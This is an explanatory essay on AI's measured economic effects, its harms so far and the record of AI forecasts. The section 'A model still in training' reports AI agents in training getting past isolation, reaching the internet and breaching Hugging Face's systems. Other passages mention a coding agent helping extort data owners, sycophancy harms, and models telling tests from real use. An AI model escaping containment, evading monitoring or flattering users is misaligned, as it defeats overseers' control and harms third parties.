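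The timing of productivity growth supports the Federal Reserve economists' doubts about AI's role. Output per hour grew by 2.0 percent in 2023, 3.2 percent in 2024 and 2.3 percent in 2025, so growth was fastest when far fewer people used AI and the models were much weaker. Over 2023 and 2024, productivity rose about 2.2 percentage points more than it would have at the old rate of 1.5 percent a year. Bick and colleagues' highest estimate for August 2024 is that AI had added only 0.9 percent to output per hour in total.

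Output per hour can also rise without any improvement in methods. A restaurant produces more per hour when its waiters serve a full room instead of a half-empty one, and a builder produces more with a bigger crane. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco therefore publishes a series that removes the effects of additional equipment, changes in the workforce's make-up, and how hard people and machines are working. Economists treat the result, a version of total factor productivity, as a better guide to technological progress than output per hour.

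Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, used this series to answer people who saw an AI boom in the headline figures. He compared headline growth of 1.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025 with adjusted growth of 0.2 percent over the year. Frey calls the second figure labour productivity, but it is total factor productivity, so part of the difference is the contribution of new equipment. Even so, his conclusion has held up in the newer data. The following breakdown for the year to the second quarter is based on the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity*, updated in August 2026.

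| Source of growth | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| People and machines working harder | 1.5 |
| More equipment per hour and changes in the workforce | 0.9 |
| Everything else, including better technology | −0.4 |
| Growth in output per hour | 2.0 |

American firms presumably did not get worse at their work in that year, so the negative figure is a reason to be cautious about the series. The bank has to estimate how hard people and machines are working, and any error in that estimate ends up in the remainder. Within the year, the remainder swung from growth at an annual rate of 2.4 percent to a fall of 2.2 percent. The J-curve could also lower the remainder while firms reorganise around AI. The series shows no sign of an AI boom, but we cannot conclude from it that AI is failing to help.

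In the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), Abdelrahman and Foerster used a statistical model to estimate whether the economy has entered a lasting period of faster growth. With data to the end of 2025, the model put the probability at 57 percent based on output per hour but only 21 percent based on adjusted total factor productivity. When they gave the model only data up to 1997, by which time the computer boom had begun, both probabilities were rising and the one based on output per hour was again higher, but neither was conclusive. The resemblance to 1997 is a reason not to dismiss a coming boom, though it is weak evidence for one because a temporary rise would look the same at this stage.

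Frey expects AI to raise productivity less than computers did because experts have to check its work, a burden he calls a verification tax. A spreadsheet does its arithmetic correctly, but a chatbot can invent a legal precedent. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a court motion with fabricated citations, which the opposing lawyers found. AI's work does need checking, but Frey treats the amount of checking as nearly fixed. One of his main examples is METR's first trial with programmers, and METR's later results are more favourable to AI.

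### Free services and better models

Some economists think the statistics miss much of what AI does. Tim Worstall argues in the Adam Smith Institute's *We don’t believe the productivity numbers about AI* that a free service can lower measured productivity. A few hundred engineers at Meta provide free calls to billions of people. Statisticians count the engineers' hours but no sales from the calls, and Worstall suspects much of AI's benefit is hidden in the same way.

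The hours are a minor part of the problem, because a few hundred engineers are a tiny share of well over a hundred million American workers. The missing benefit matters more. If 200 million Americans each got $20 a month of value from free chatbots, the statistics would leave out $48 billion a year, but that is only about 0.15 percent of American GDP. People may value chatbots much more than that, but the statistics mainly miss the value of using them at home. When an insurance company uses AI to handle claims with fewer hours of work, its measured productivity rises even if the AI was free.

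Changes in quality are also hard to measure. *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), a paper on the Bank of Canada's website, estimates that American spending on computing for AI grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, and that AI output grew by more than 2,000 percent a year after adjusting for chip efficiency and better algorithms. Official statistics would show faster growth if they adopted such an adjustment. But users did not become twenty times better off each year, since someone who can generate a hundred drafts of a letter for what five used to cost still sends only one.

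### What share prices imply

Investors care about future profits, so share prices might reflect gains that output statistics do not yet show. Blumenfeld, Hazell, Lian and Schaab test this idea in *The macroeconomic effect of AI*. According to Mint, they measured how strongly each company's share price moves with an index of AI stocks, then tested whether this link is stronger for companies that spend more on programmers' pay. They excluded software companies and the chip industry, whose shares rise with AI because they sell it. That left firms such as eBay and Airbnb, which depend on programmers but sell something else.

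One study found that from November 2022 to December 2025, AI raised the market's valuation of software-engineering productivity by the same amount as a permanent 32.6 percent increase in that productivity would have. This figure reflects investors' forecasts, so programmers may not yet be 32.6 percent more productive. If investors discount the future at 7 percent a year, they would place the same value on a permanent 64 percent gain that began only after ten years.

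The estimate depends on share prices, so if AI shares are overpriced, the 32.6 percent figure is too high. Companies with many programmers may also differ in other ways that make their shares follow AI stocks. Still, the result is consistent with national statistics that show little change. If programmers' work made up 2 percent of the economy, making it 32.6 percent more productive would add about 0.65 percent to output as a one-time increase.

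### Labour's share of income

Workers' pay fell to 53.0 percent of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since Bureau of Labor Statistics records began in 1947. On a broader measure, employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of all income in the economy, as International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026). The two figures differ mainly because the broader measure includes government and housing and leaves out the earnings of the self-employed.

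The fall in workers' share of business output seems to have a cause other than AI replacing workers, though economists would expect such replacement to lower the share. The bureau's figures imply that the share fell by about 0.9 percentage points over the year, with roughly three-quarters of the fall coming in the second quarter of 2026. Gradual automation would not normally produce such a sudden drop. In that quarter, businesses' prices rose at an annual rate of 7 percent, while hourly pay rose at 4 percent. Building AI may have contributed to the fall by making chips scarce and expensive.

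A study by Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis, summarised in Swedroe's *AI Is Growing the Pie*, does find that AI shifts income away from workers. They compared industries across American states from 2017 to 2024. Where exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between industries), output was 7 to 10 percent higher by 2024 and employment was about 4 percent higher. Workers received about 29 percent of the additional output, roughly half their usual share.

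These effects are suspiciously large. In late 2024, workers estimated that AI was saving them only 1.4 percent of their hours. Johnston and Makridis also date the effects from 2021, before ChatGPT, when only a few early tools such as GitHub Copilot were available. Economies were also recovering from the pandemic then, and industries full of office workers may have done well because their staff could work from home.

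### How large an effect would stand out?

The time savings that workers report imply that AI is adding about half a percentage point to annual productivity growth, and Realtid cites estimates of 0.25 to 0.5 points. Since the start of 2024, annualized quarterly growth in output per hour has ranged from −0.1 to 4.5 percent, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so a half-point contribution from AI would be hard to detect.

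Revisions to the productivity figures also make AI's effect hard to see. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported that output per hour had grown by 1.9 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2025, and now puts the figure at 2.7 percent. It first put annualised growth in the fourth quarter at 2.8 percent, had cut this to 1.8 percent by May, when Frey wrote, and now puts it at 1.2 percent.

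Averaging more quarters makes the swings partly cancel out. If they are independent of each other, the average over *n* quarters has a standard error of 1.5 / √*n*. An increase in growth has an even chance of standing out once it is twice the standard error, which happens after

number of quarters = (2 × 1.5 / increase in growth)²

| Increase in annual growth | Time until it has an even chance of standing out |
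|---|---|
| 0.07 points (Acemoglu's forecast) | About 460 years |
| 0.25 points | 36 years |
| 0.5 points | 9 years |
| 1 point | A little over 2 years |
| 2 points | About 7 months |
| 5 points | One quarter |

The national figures therefore cannot be expected to confirm or refute an effect of the size that present use implies. They are not proof that AI is useless, nor are they grounds for crediting AI with one good quarter, such as the third quarter of 2026, when output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent.

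The same figures do rule out very large effects. Productivity growth has averaged 2.5 percent a year since the start of 2024, with a margin of error of about one point, so the underlying rate was probably no higher than 3.5 percent. AI could have added more than two points a year only if growth without it had been below the pre-pandemic average of 1.5 percent. For AI to have added five points, productivity would have had to fall every year without it. AI has not abruptly displaced large numbers of workers either. Total hours worked rose by 0.2 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. They would have fallen by about 5 percent if AI had eliminated a twentieth of all work and nothing had replaced it.

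These limits apply only to the recent past. They are consistent with both the Anthropic Institute's modest scenario and its extreme one, which hardly differ before 2027. But if growth did jump to 15 percent, the bureau would not need years to detect it, since it published its first figures for the third quarter of 2026 five weeks after the quarter ended.

Even a clear rise in growth would leave its cause uncertain. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026) gives average growth of 3.3 percent a year from 1996 to 2004 and 1.5 percent from 2005 to 2022, so the trend can move by nearly two percentage points without generative AI. Comparing workers or industries that are exposed to AI with those that aren't removes many of the influences they share, and can reveal smaller effects sooner. But such comparisons measure only differences, so if AI made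 every industry 1 percent more productive, a comparison between industries would show no effect.

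## Harms so far, and whether harm waits for wide adoption

Most of the harms people fear from AI would not show up in statistics on jobs and output. Criminals could empty thousands of bank accounts, or a chatbot could encourage somebody's delusions, without any visible change in GDP. Evidence about such harms has to come from individual cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect harms to arrive slowly for much the same reason as benefits. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, they write that both "are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". Someone has to turn a better model into a product, and other people have to use it, so society has many chances to intervene.

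Slow adoption gives society decades to prepare for AI's harms only if those harms require many users. Narayanan and Kapoor have since accepted that some do not. AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but thought the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons made AI abnormal. They reply that their argument about misuse never depended on slow diffusion, since attackers can use AI without having to reorganise an organisation. The argument depends on the *offence-defence balance*, meaning whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on *resilience*, society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them.

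The AI Futures Project goes further and expects AI's most important effects, good or bad, to come from a few users such as AI companies, governments and armed forces. Even a single use by one of them can matter. In April 2025 critics suspected that the US government had taken its tariff formula from a chatbot, which would have required only one conversation. The government denied it.

The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes a 2025 case in which one person used Anthropic's coding agent to steal data and extort its owners. The agent helped choose what to steal and how much ransom to demand. This harm came after Anthropic had released the agent to the public, but it did not depend on other people adopting it.

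### Elections

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that he was worried about AI manipulating voters in the 2024 election. Many others gave similar warnings. Narayanan and Kapoor later examined 78 election deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos, and concluded, in the words of their title, that political misinformation "is not an AI Problem" (AI as Normal Technology, *At a glance*). In September 2025 they wrote that the predicted manipulation had not happened.

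Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that, in experiments, text written by AI can change people's beliefs as effectively as text written by humans. They wrote that people have used AI for manipulation in the real world, but not yet widely, and that this could increase as the models improve.

Slow adoption is a poor explanation for why the harm did not arrive when predicted. By 2024 anyone could generate a fake photograph or a thousand political messages at little cost. A more likely reason is that writing was never the hard part of propaganda. If a campaign spends a tenth of its budget on producing messages and the rest on getting people to see and believe them, making the messages free cuts its costs by only a tenth. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's general point about bottlenecks, but the difficulty of reaching and persuading people might last much longer than a delay in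 adoption, or disappear if AI became far more persuasive than people.

Companies also took precautions. OpenAI restricts the use of its products for political campaigning and investigates influence operations, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). In the same document, OpenAI moved persuasion out of its system for tracking severe risks but kept cybersecurity in it. Nobody knows how much the precautions contributed to the quiet elections. A study of deepfakes also wouldn't reveal personal messages that changed a few thousand votes in a close race, because researchers can study only the fakes that somebody noticed.

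### Companions and flattery

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the simple chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, warned in 1976 that even brief contact with it could cause delusional thinking in normal people. Few later forecasters emphasized this risk. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that most observers were surprised by the spread of AI companions and by the harm from *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user. The harm includes what people call "AI psychosis", in which someone's delusions begin or worsen during conversations with a chatbot.

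Tens of millions of people use companion apps, according to Bengio and colleagues, and a small minority of them show signs of being lonelier and spending less time with other people. If 1 percent of an app's 30 million users became lonelier, that would be 300,000 people. But lonely people may also be more likely to use companion apps, so we can't tell from this pattern how much of the loneliness the apps cause.

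Unlike an attack on a computer system, this harm became important only because so many people used chatbots. Wide use also made it visible. Suppose a model triggers a crisis in one user in 10,000. A company that tested it on 1,000 people would have about a 10 percent chance of seeing any cases, but releasing it to 100 million people would cause about 10,000.

The companion case therefore fits the claim that risks arise in deployment, but the delay Narayanan and Kapoor expect did not protect anyone. A person can start confiding in a chatbot in an evening, without waiting for a firm to redesign its procedures. Millions of people were using these products before researchers could study the effects of months of use. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from the case that AI's social effects are harder to predict than its capabilities, so institutions should prepare to react quickly to harms nobody forecast.

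### Weak codes

The cryptography case began with a flaw in HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that nobody was using. Browsers use digital signatures to check that a website is genuine. HAWK's designers meant it to resist quantum computers, which could break most current signature methods if someone built a powerful enough one. HAWK had survived two years of expert review and was one of nine candidates in the third round of a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency (NIST, *Round 3 Additional Signatures*).

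Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. One researcher, not an expert in this kind of cryptography, gave it occasional guidance. HAWK hides its secret key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the model found a symmetry in the lattice that shortens the search for the key. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to be as secure as intended, which removed much of its appeal.

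The response to the attack on HAWK worked well. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave the US government and industry advance copies of its research. An independent cryptographer confirmed the attack within about five hours of the public announcement, and the designers withdrew HAWK after about 17 hours, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026). The designers had already known about the attack for weeks, so the response was slower than the 17 hours suggest.

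HAWK was also an unusually easy case. No organisation had to replace it, the competition had eight other candidates, and anyone could check the attack by running it. The same model's attack on a weakened version of AES, a cipher used worldwide, took much longer to check. The model found that attack in a week, but two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The attack does not threaten full AES.

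Anthropic warned in July that cryptographic methods already in use might contain flaws that language models would soon find. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that researchers at both companies, working independently with unreleased models, had found flaws in cryptographic methods that the internet relies on. The flaws are in the mathematics, so fixing a software bug will not remove them. The companies say that the public is in no immediate danger and that the newer post-quantum standards do not have these flaws.

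OpenAI and Anthropic alerted the US government to the weaknesses in cryptography before telling the public, and they are withholding their methods. They now plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. The National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. The New York Times reported that the agency had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies argue that stopping legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries.

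Nobody has reported an attack that uses these weaknesses, and Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly say that harm will begin only if someone exploits them. But two laboratories created this danger with models that the public has never used, and a single capable attacker could exploit the weaknesses.

Defence, by contrast, requires wide adoption. If organisations switch to the new standards at an even pace over five years, and an attacker rediscovers the weaknesses after one year, 80 percent of organisations will still be unprotected. If the switch takes eighteen months, only a third will be. Slow adoption, which protects workers from sudden job losses, makes this danger worse.

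Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that rivals can match the capabilities of leading models within months. They conclude that governments should use that time to build resilience, because restrictions on AI can't keep those capabilities from others for long. If their estimate is right, the early warning will mainly help organisations that can adapt within months.

It is already too late to protect some encrypted data. The NSA says attackers are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it later, according to Lupa.cz's *Našli jsme slabiny v šifrování, které chrání internet*. If someone copies a hospital's records today and learns to decrypt them in five years, the hospital cannot protect those copies by changing its encryption next spring.

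### A model still in training

OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in late September 2026 because an AI agent in training, which should have been cut off from the internet, gained access to it and reached another company's chatbot. The incident involved no customers. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company resumed training in October with internet access blocked.

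OpenAI had reason to expect something like this. In July, models in an internal test had reached the internet and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, the company paused some training for two weeks and said that developing and testing models internally was becoming riskier as they grew more capable, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. More than a year earlier, *AI 2027* had placed the main danger inside an AI company. Its scenario, however, involves a system that schemes against its makers, and these incidents are not evidence of that.

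Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay by two long-standing critics of predictions of environmental catastrophe, finds little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face case acted of their own volition, but still finds cause for concern because software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. Other sceptics blame such incidents on poor programming or poor security. They may be right, but that is reassuring only if companies can fix their security faster than their models get better at finding holes in it.

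After July, OpenAI removed some of the connections through which models might reach the internet but kept others for purposes such as logging. These changes did not prevent the September incident. AI agents that the company set to search for weaknesses found them in almost every service that still gave models limited access. OpenAI now cuts the whole training system off from the internet and keeps testing the barrier.

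Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a model with tools and a task is already in use, even if its only user is the company training it. The claim that risks arise in deployment would still hold, but it would no longer imply that society has decades, or even months, between development and risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats research, use by the company's own staff and public release as separate stages, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. This division is more useful than a single line between development and deployment because each stage exposes different people to different risks.

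The incidents also bear on whether people can control AI without first solving alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor favour familiar safeguards, such as monitoring AI systems and limiting their access to what they need. The AI Futures Project agrees that these can work while AI is close to human level, but likens using them against a superhuman system to relying on a good password against a national intelligence agency. OpenAI's models got past such safeguards in 2026, though the company discovered what had happened and stopped.

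The company says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment during training, so it depends more on isolation and monitoring at that stage. It uses several layers of protection in case one fails. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also favour many defences, with alignment as only one of them, and consider resilience the most neglected. The two sides therefore disagree less in practice than in theory. They differ on whether any set of defences will hold against much more capable systems, which the incidents of 2026 cannot settle.

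### What incident records miss

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects reports of AI incidents and hazards. One entry, *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), which has an AI-generated summary, covers the discovery of HAWK's weakness, although no working system was compromised. Recording such hazards is sensible, but it means that the number of entries does not measure how many people have been harmed. The number could also rise because journalists wrote more about AI.

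Many harms never enter such records. Someone who loses money to a fraudster may not know that AI wrote the messages, and a company that finds a breach may not disclose it. Bengio and colleagues say that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images is well documented, but that there is only limited systematic data on how common and severe these harms are. The public knows about the incidents at OpenAI largely because the company disclosed them. Armed forces disclose much less, so it is hard to check the AI Futures Project's claim about military use against public records.

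Even with a complete list of incidents, outsiders could not calculate their rate without knowing how many training runs gave a model a similar opportunity. Two escapes in twenty runs would be alarming, while two in ten million would suggest that the barriers almost always hold. Records also leave out harm that people prevented. HAWK's withdrawal spared its future users an expensive replacement, but no list of incidents will include the attacks it prevented.

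The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is weak evidence about the risk of a rare one. If the risk had been the same in each of the four years since ChatGPT's release, the chance of seeing no catastrophe would be (1 − yearly risk)^4, which is close to 1 when the yearly risk is small.

| Yearly risk of catastrophe | Chance of four years without one |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 96% |
| 10% | 66% |
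| 30% | 24% |
| 50% | 6% |

After four quiet years, someone who began by thinking that risks of 1 and 10 percent a year were equally likely should put the odds at about 59 to 41 in favour of the lower one. Those years are fairly good evidence against a risk of 50 percent a year, but they barely distinguish a low risk from an intolerable one, and they are also what we would expect if there were no risk at all.

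The calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, but the systems keep changing. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current AI lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently. They considered evidence published before December 2025, which was before the incidents at OpenAI. Tests before release can't fully make up for the missing experience, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

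Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could help determine whether it is. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements ruled out an impact. They want governments to prioritize reducing such uncertainty. The AI Futures Project objects that the line between speculative and ordinary risks is arbitrary, since experts also disagree widely about the chance of nuclear war. It also argues that uncertainty is no reason to act as if AI were safe.

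Cryptography researchers spent almost a decade developing post-quantum standards to protect against attacks by quantum computers, although no such attack had happened and nobody had built a machine capable of one. AI has since found weaknesses in the older codes, and organisations can now switch to those standards. Narayanan and Kapoor can count this preparation as resilience because it did not require anyone to stop building quantum computers. It is a weaker precedent for pausing AI development, which could delay benefits as well as harms and would need a stronger justification.

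## Forecasts, bets and how they have turned out

Anyone preparing for AI has to rely on forecasts, and it matters whether a forecast is about what AI will be able to do or about how it will affect society. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but their median for the full automation of labour was 2116.

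Some of that 69-year gap may be an expected delay between capability and adoption. But the dates are unreliable. The medians were 2060 and 2164 a year earlier, and rewording a question can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years.

### The AI 2027 team changes its dates

The *AI 2027* team has revised its forecasts in both directions. During 2025, according to the joint essay in Asterisk, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen all moved their median dates for strong AGI later because of events and improvements to their model. In 2026 the team moved its dates earlier, but those dates were for different milestones.

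An *Automated Coder* is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* is AI that such a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The table combines the Asterisk figures with those in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

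| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Larsen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 | 2031 |
| Late 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 | 2033 |
| Early 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | – |

thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Lifland as having previously expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in about 2030, so his median for that moved about three years, to 2027. His 2035 median was for something else. Kokotajlo's forecast moved less, since in August he had already given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

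The closest match to strong AGI in the November forecast is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. Team members' estimates of the chance that this happens before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent. Even the lowest estimate is a large change for people whose median forecasts a year earlier were 2030 or later.

METR's investigation of Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues inferred from it that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Their model had given this less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive on the team. They then projected the trend in several ways, which gave dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028.

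The agreement among these answers is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them draw on data from one company. The 1.7 figure also depends on METR's guess, which outsiders cannot check, that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, the bottom of METR's range, the same guess implies that AI sped it up by a factor of about 1.24. That would have surprised fewer people; thezvi reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor between 1.15 and 1.3 for 2026.

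Mowshowitz thought the revision went in a sensible direction but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Since August the team has also assumed in its forecasts that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If companies or governments do, 2027 could pass without such a system and nobody would learn whether the forecast was right.

### Scoring *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has also graded its original scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that the things the team could measure were advancing at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted a best score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annual revenue was higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

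The 65 percent figure depends on several choices. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75 percent, but seven of them concern computing power, so the team averaged by category instead. Time horizons were on schedule when compared with the team's model, but a third too slow when compared with a published graph that the team had drawn wrongly. By August the overall figure was between 70 and 90 percent, according to the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The clearest miss was the scenario's political prediction that China's government would have merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, as nothing like that seems to have happened.

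Critics thought the 65 percent figure was too generous. A commenter at Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's speed-up of research, which drives the whole scenario, was only 17 percent of what the team had predicted, and that benchmark scores and data centres had raised the average. Someone noted in reply that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's forecast.

By November the same team believed the research speed-up was ahead of the scenario. Some of that change must be real, but it also shows how little anyone knew about the speed-up in either month. The earlier score was low partly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

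The prediction in *AI 2027* about the length of tasks AI can do is easier to measure. At the scenario's pace, AI should be able to complete tasks that take a person about three working weeks, or 120 hours, with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos managed about four hours in the spring. Doubling every 3.6 months from there would give about 15 hours in December, an eighth of the prediction. Naam's figures for work inside OpenAI and Google are lower still. *AI 2027* can therefore be ahead of events or behind them, depending on whether one looks at the speed of research or the length of tasks.

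### What both camps expected by 2029

Narayanan and Kapoor rarely attach dates to their predictions, so their joint essay with the *AI 2027* team is one of the few places where events can prove them wrong. Both groups thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would match or beat human experts on every capability benchmark cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. OpenAI abandoned one of those benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, in February 2026 because of leaked problems and faulty checks, not perfect scores.

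They also agreed that none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. This looks reasonable after ShellBench, where the best agent completed fewer than half of its errands correctly in all three attempts. But hardly any outcome would contradict forecasts worded as cautiously as "possible" and "not surprised".

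The essay's boldest prediction was that in early 2029 the world would probably look much as it did in 2025, with people still employed to do most things and AI unable to discover new science independently. The prediction about employment has held so far, but the one about science has already failed in mathematics and cryptography, more than two years before that date. Claude Mythos Preview found its attack on HAWK with only occasional guidance from a researcher, and in November, as Mowshowitz reported, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis.

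Few readers in 2025 would have taken the prediction to allow for a year like 2026, and people from both camps signed it. A defender could stress the word "independently", because people chose these problems and worked alongside the models, or could argue that mathematics is not science. The prediction may still hold for biology or materials, where a discovery needs a laboratory.

### Forecasters who were too slow

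Researchers have also scored forecasts by people in neither camp. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together 169 participants for a tournament on long-term risks. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record of predicting many kinds of events. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers.

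*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. Both also expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters underestimated its progress most, on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Their habit of assuming that things change slowly, which works well in geopolitics, probably made these forecasts less accurate.

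Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public again underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Todd, whom critics had accused of believing company hype, also underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd suggests adjusting their forecasts, because what they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

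AI capabilities have sometimes arrived later than forecasters expected, and economic effects sooner. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses an AI Digest survey whose respondents expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. The actual score was 81 percent. The respondents also predicted only about half of the revenue that the leading AI companies earned.

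In 2025, a forecaster wrote that language models could not compete with the best humans at forecasting political and social questions. A year later, in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the same forecaster judged that the models were close. AI agents held five of the top ten places in a forecasting contest that was still running.

### Radiologists, programmers and beginners

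In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. When the five years ended in 2021, hospitals were still training radiologists, and many struggled to recruit enough of them.

Hinton's remark combined a forecast about what AI could do with advice that depended on how it would affect the need for radiologists. Even if he had been right about the scans, the advice would not have followed. A radiologist who spends 40 percent of the day reading scans, and who reads them twice as fast with AI, can handle 25 percent more patients. The gain is no larger because the other 60 percent of the job, which includes talking to patients and other doctors, takes as long as before. The hospital then needs fewer radiologists only if demand grows by less than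 25 percent, and faster readings may encourage doctors to order more scans.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts as misses both the radiology forecast and Amodei's prediction in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Amodei may have been wrong mainly about the date. In the study by Demirer and colleagues, programmers who had adopted all three generations of AI tools produced 17.3 times as many lines of code as they would have without them. If they still typed as much by hand as before, AI wrote about 94 percent of the total. But they released only 1.3 times as much software, so a correct forecast about lines of code would have been a poor guide to programmers' output or jobs.

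Amodei's forecast about work has until 2030 to come true. In May 2025 he warned that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*). Young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen, in line with his warning, but so far by much less than half. Experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expect big technology firms to keep hiring few beginners, and some blame AI.

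### Asking everyone the same questions

Forecasts by different people are hard to compare when one is about code and another about unemployment. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues therefore put the same questions to 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

They described three levels that AI might reach by 2030. At the slow level, it can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. At the moderate level, it can do almost all of those that take five days. At the rapid level, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

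Four groups gave similar odds of moderate or rapid AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, economists put the chance at 61 percent, AI experts at 62 percent, superforecasters at 55 percent and the public at 59 percent. Economists gave rapid progress alone a 14 percent chance.

These economists' growth forecasts depend little on how fast AI progresses. Their median forecast for growth in 2050 was 2.5 percent a year overall and 3.5 percent if progress is rapid, meaning that AI soon surpasses people at most tasks. They put the chance of rapid progress at 14 percent, which implies a forecast of about 2.3 percent without it. By this rough calculation, raising that chance to 50 percent would raise expected growth by only about 0.4 percentage points.

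Karger and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by measuring the sources of disagreement. People differed more within each group than between groups, and experts disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, not how soon it would arrive, although Cunningham had argued the reverse. If Karger and colleagues are right, better benchmarks will not get experts to agree, because they would still disagree about the economic effects of the same AI.

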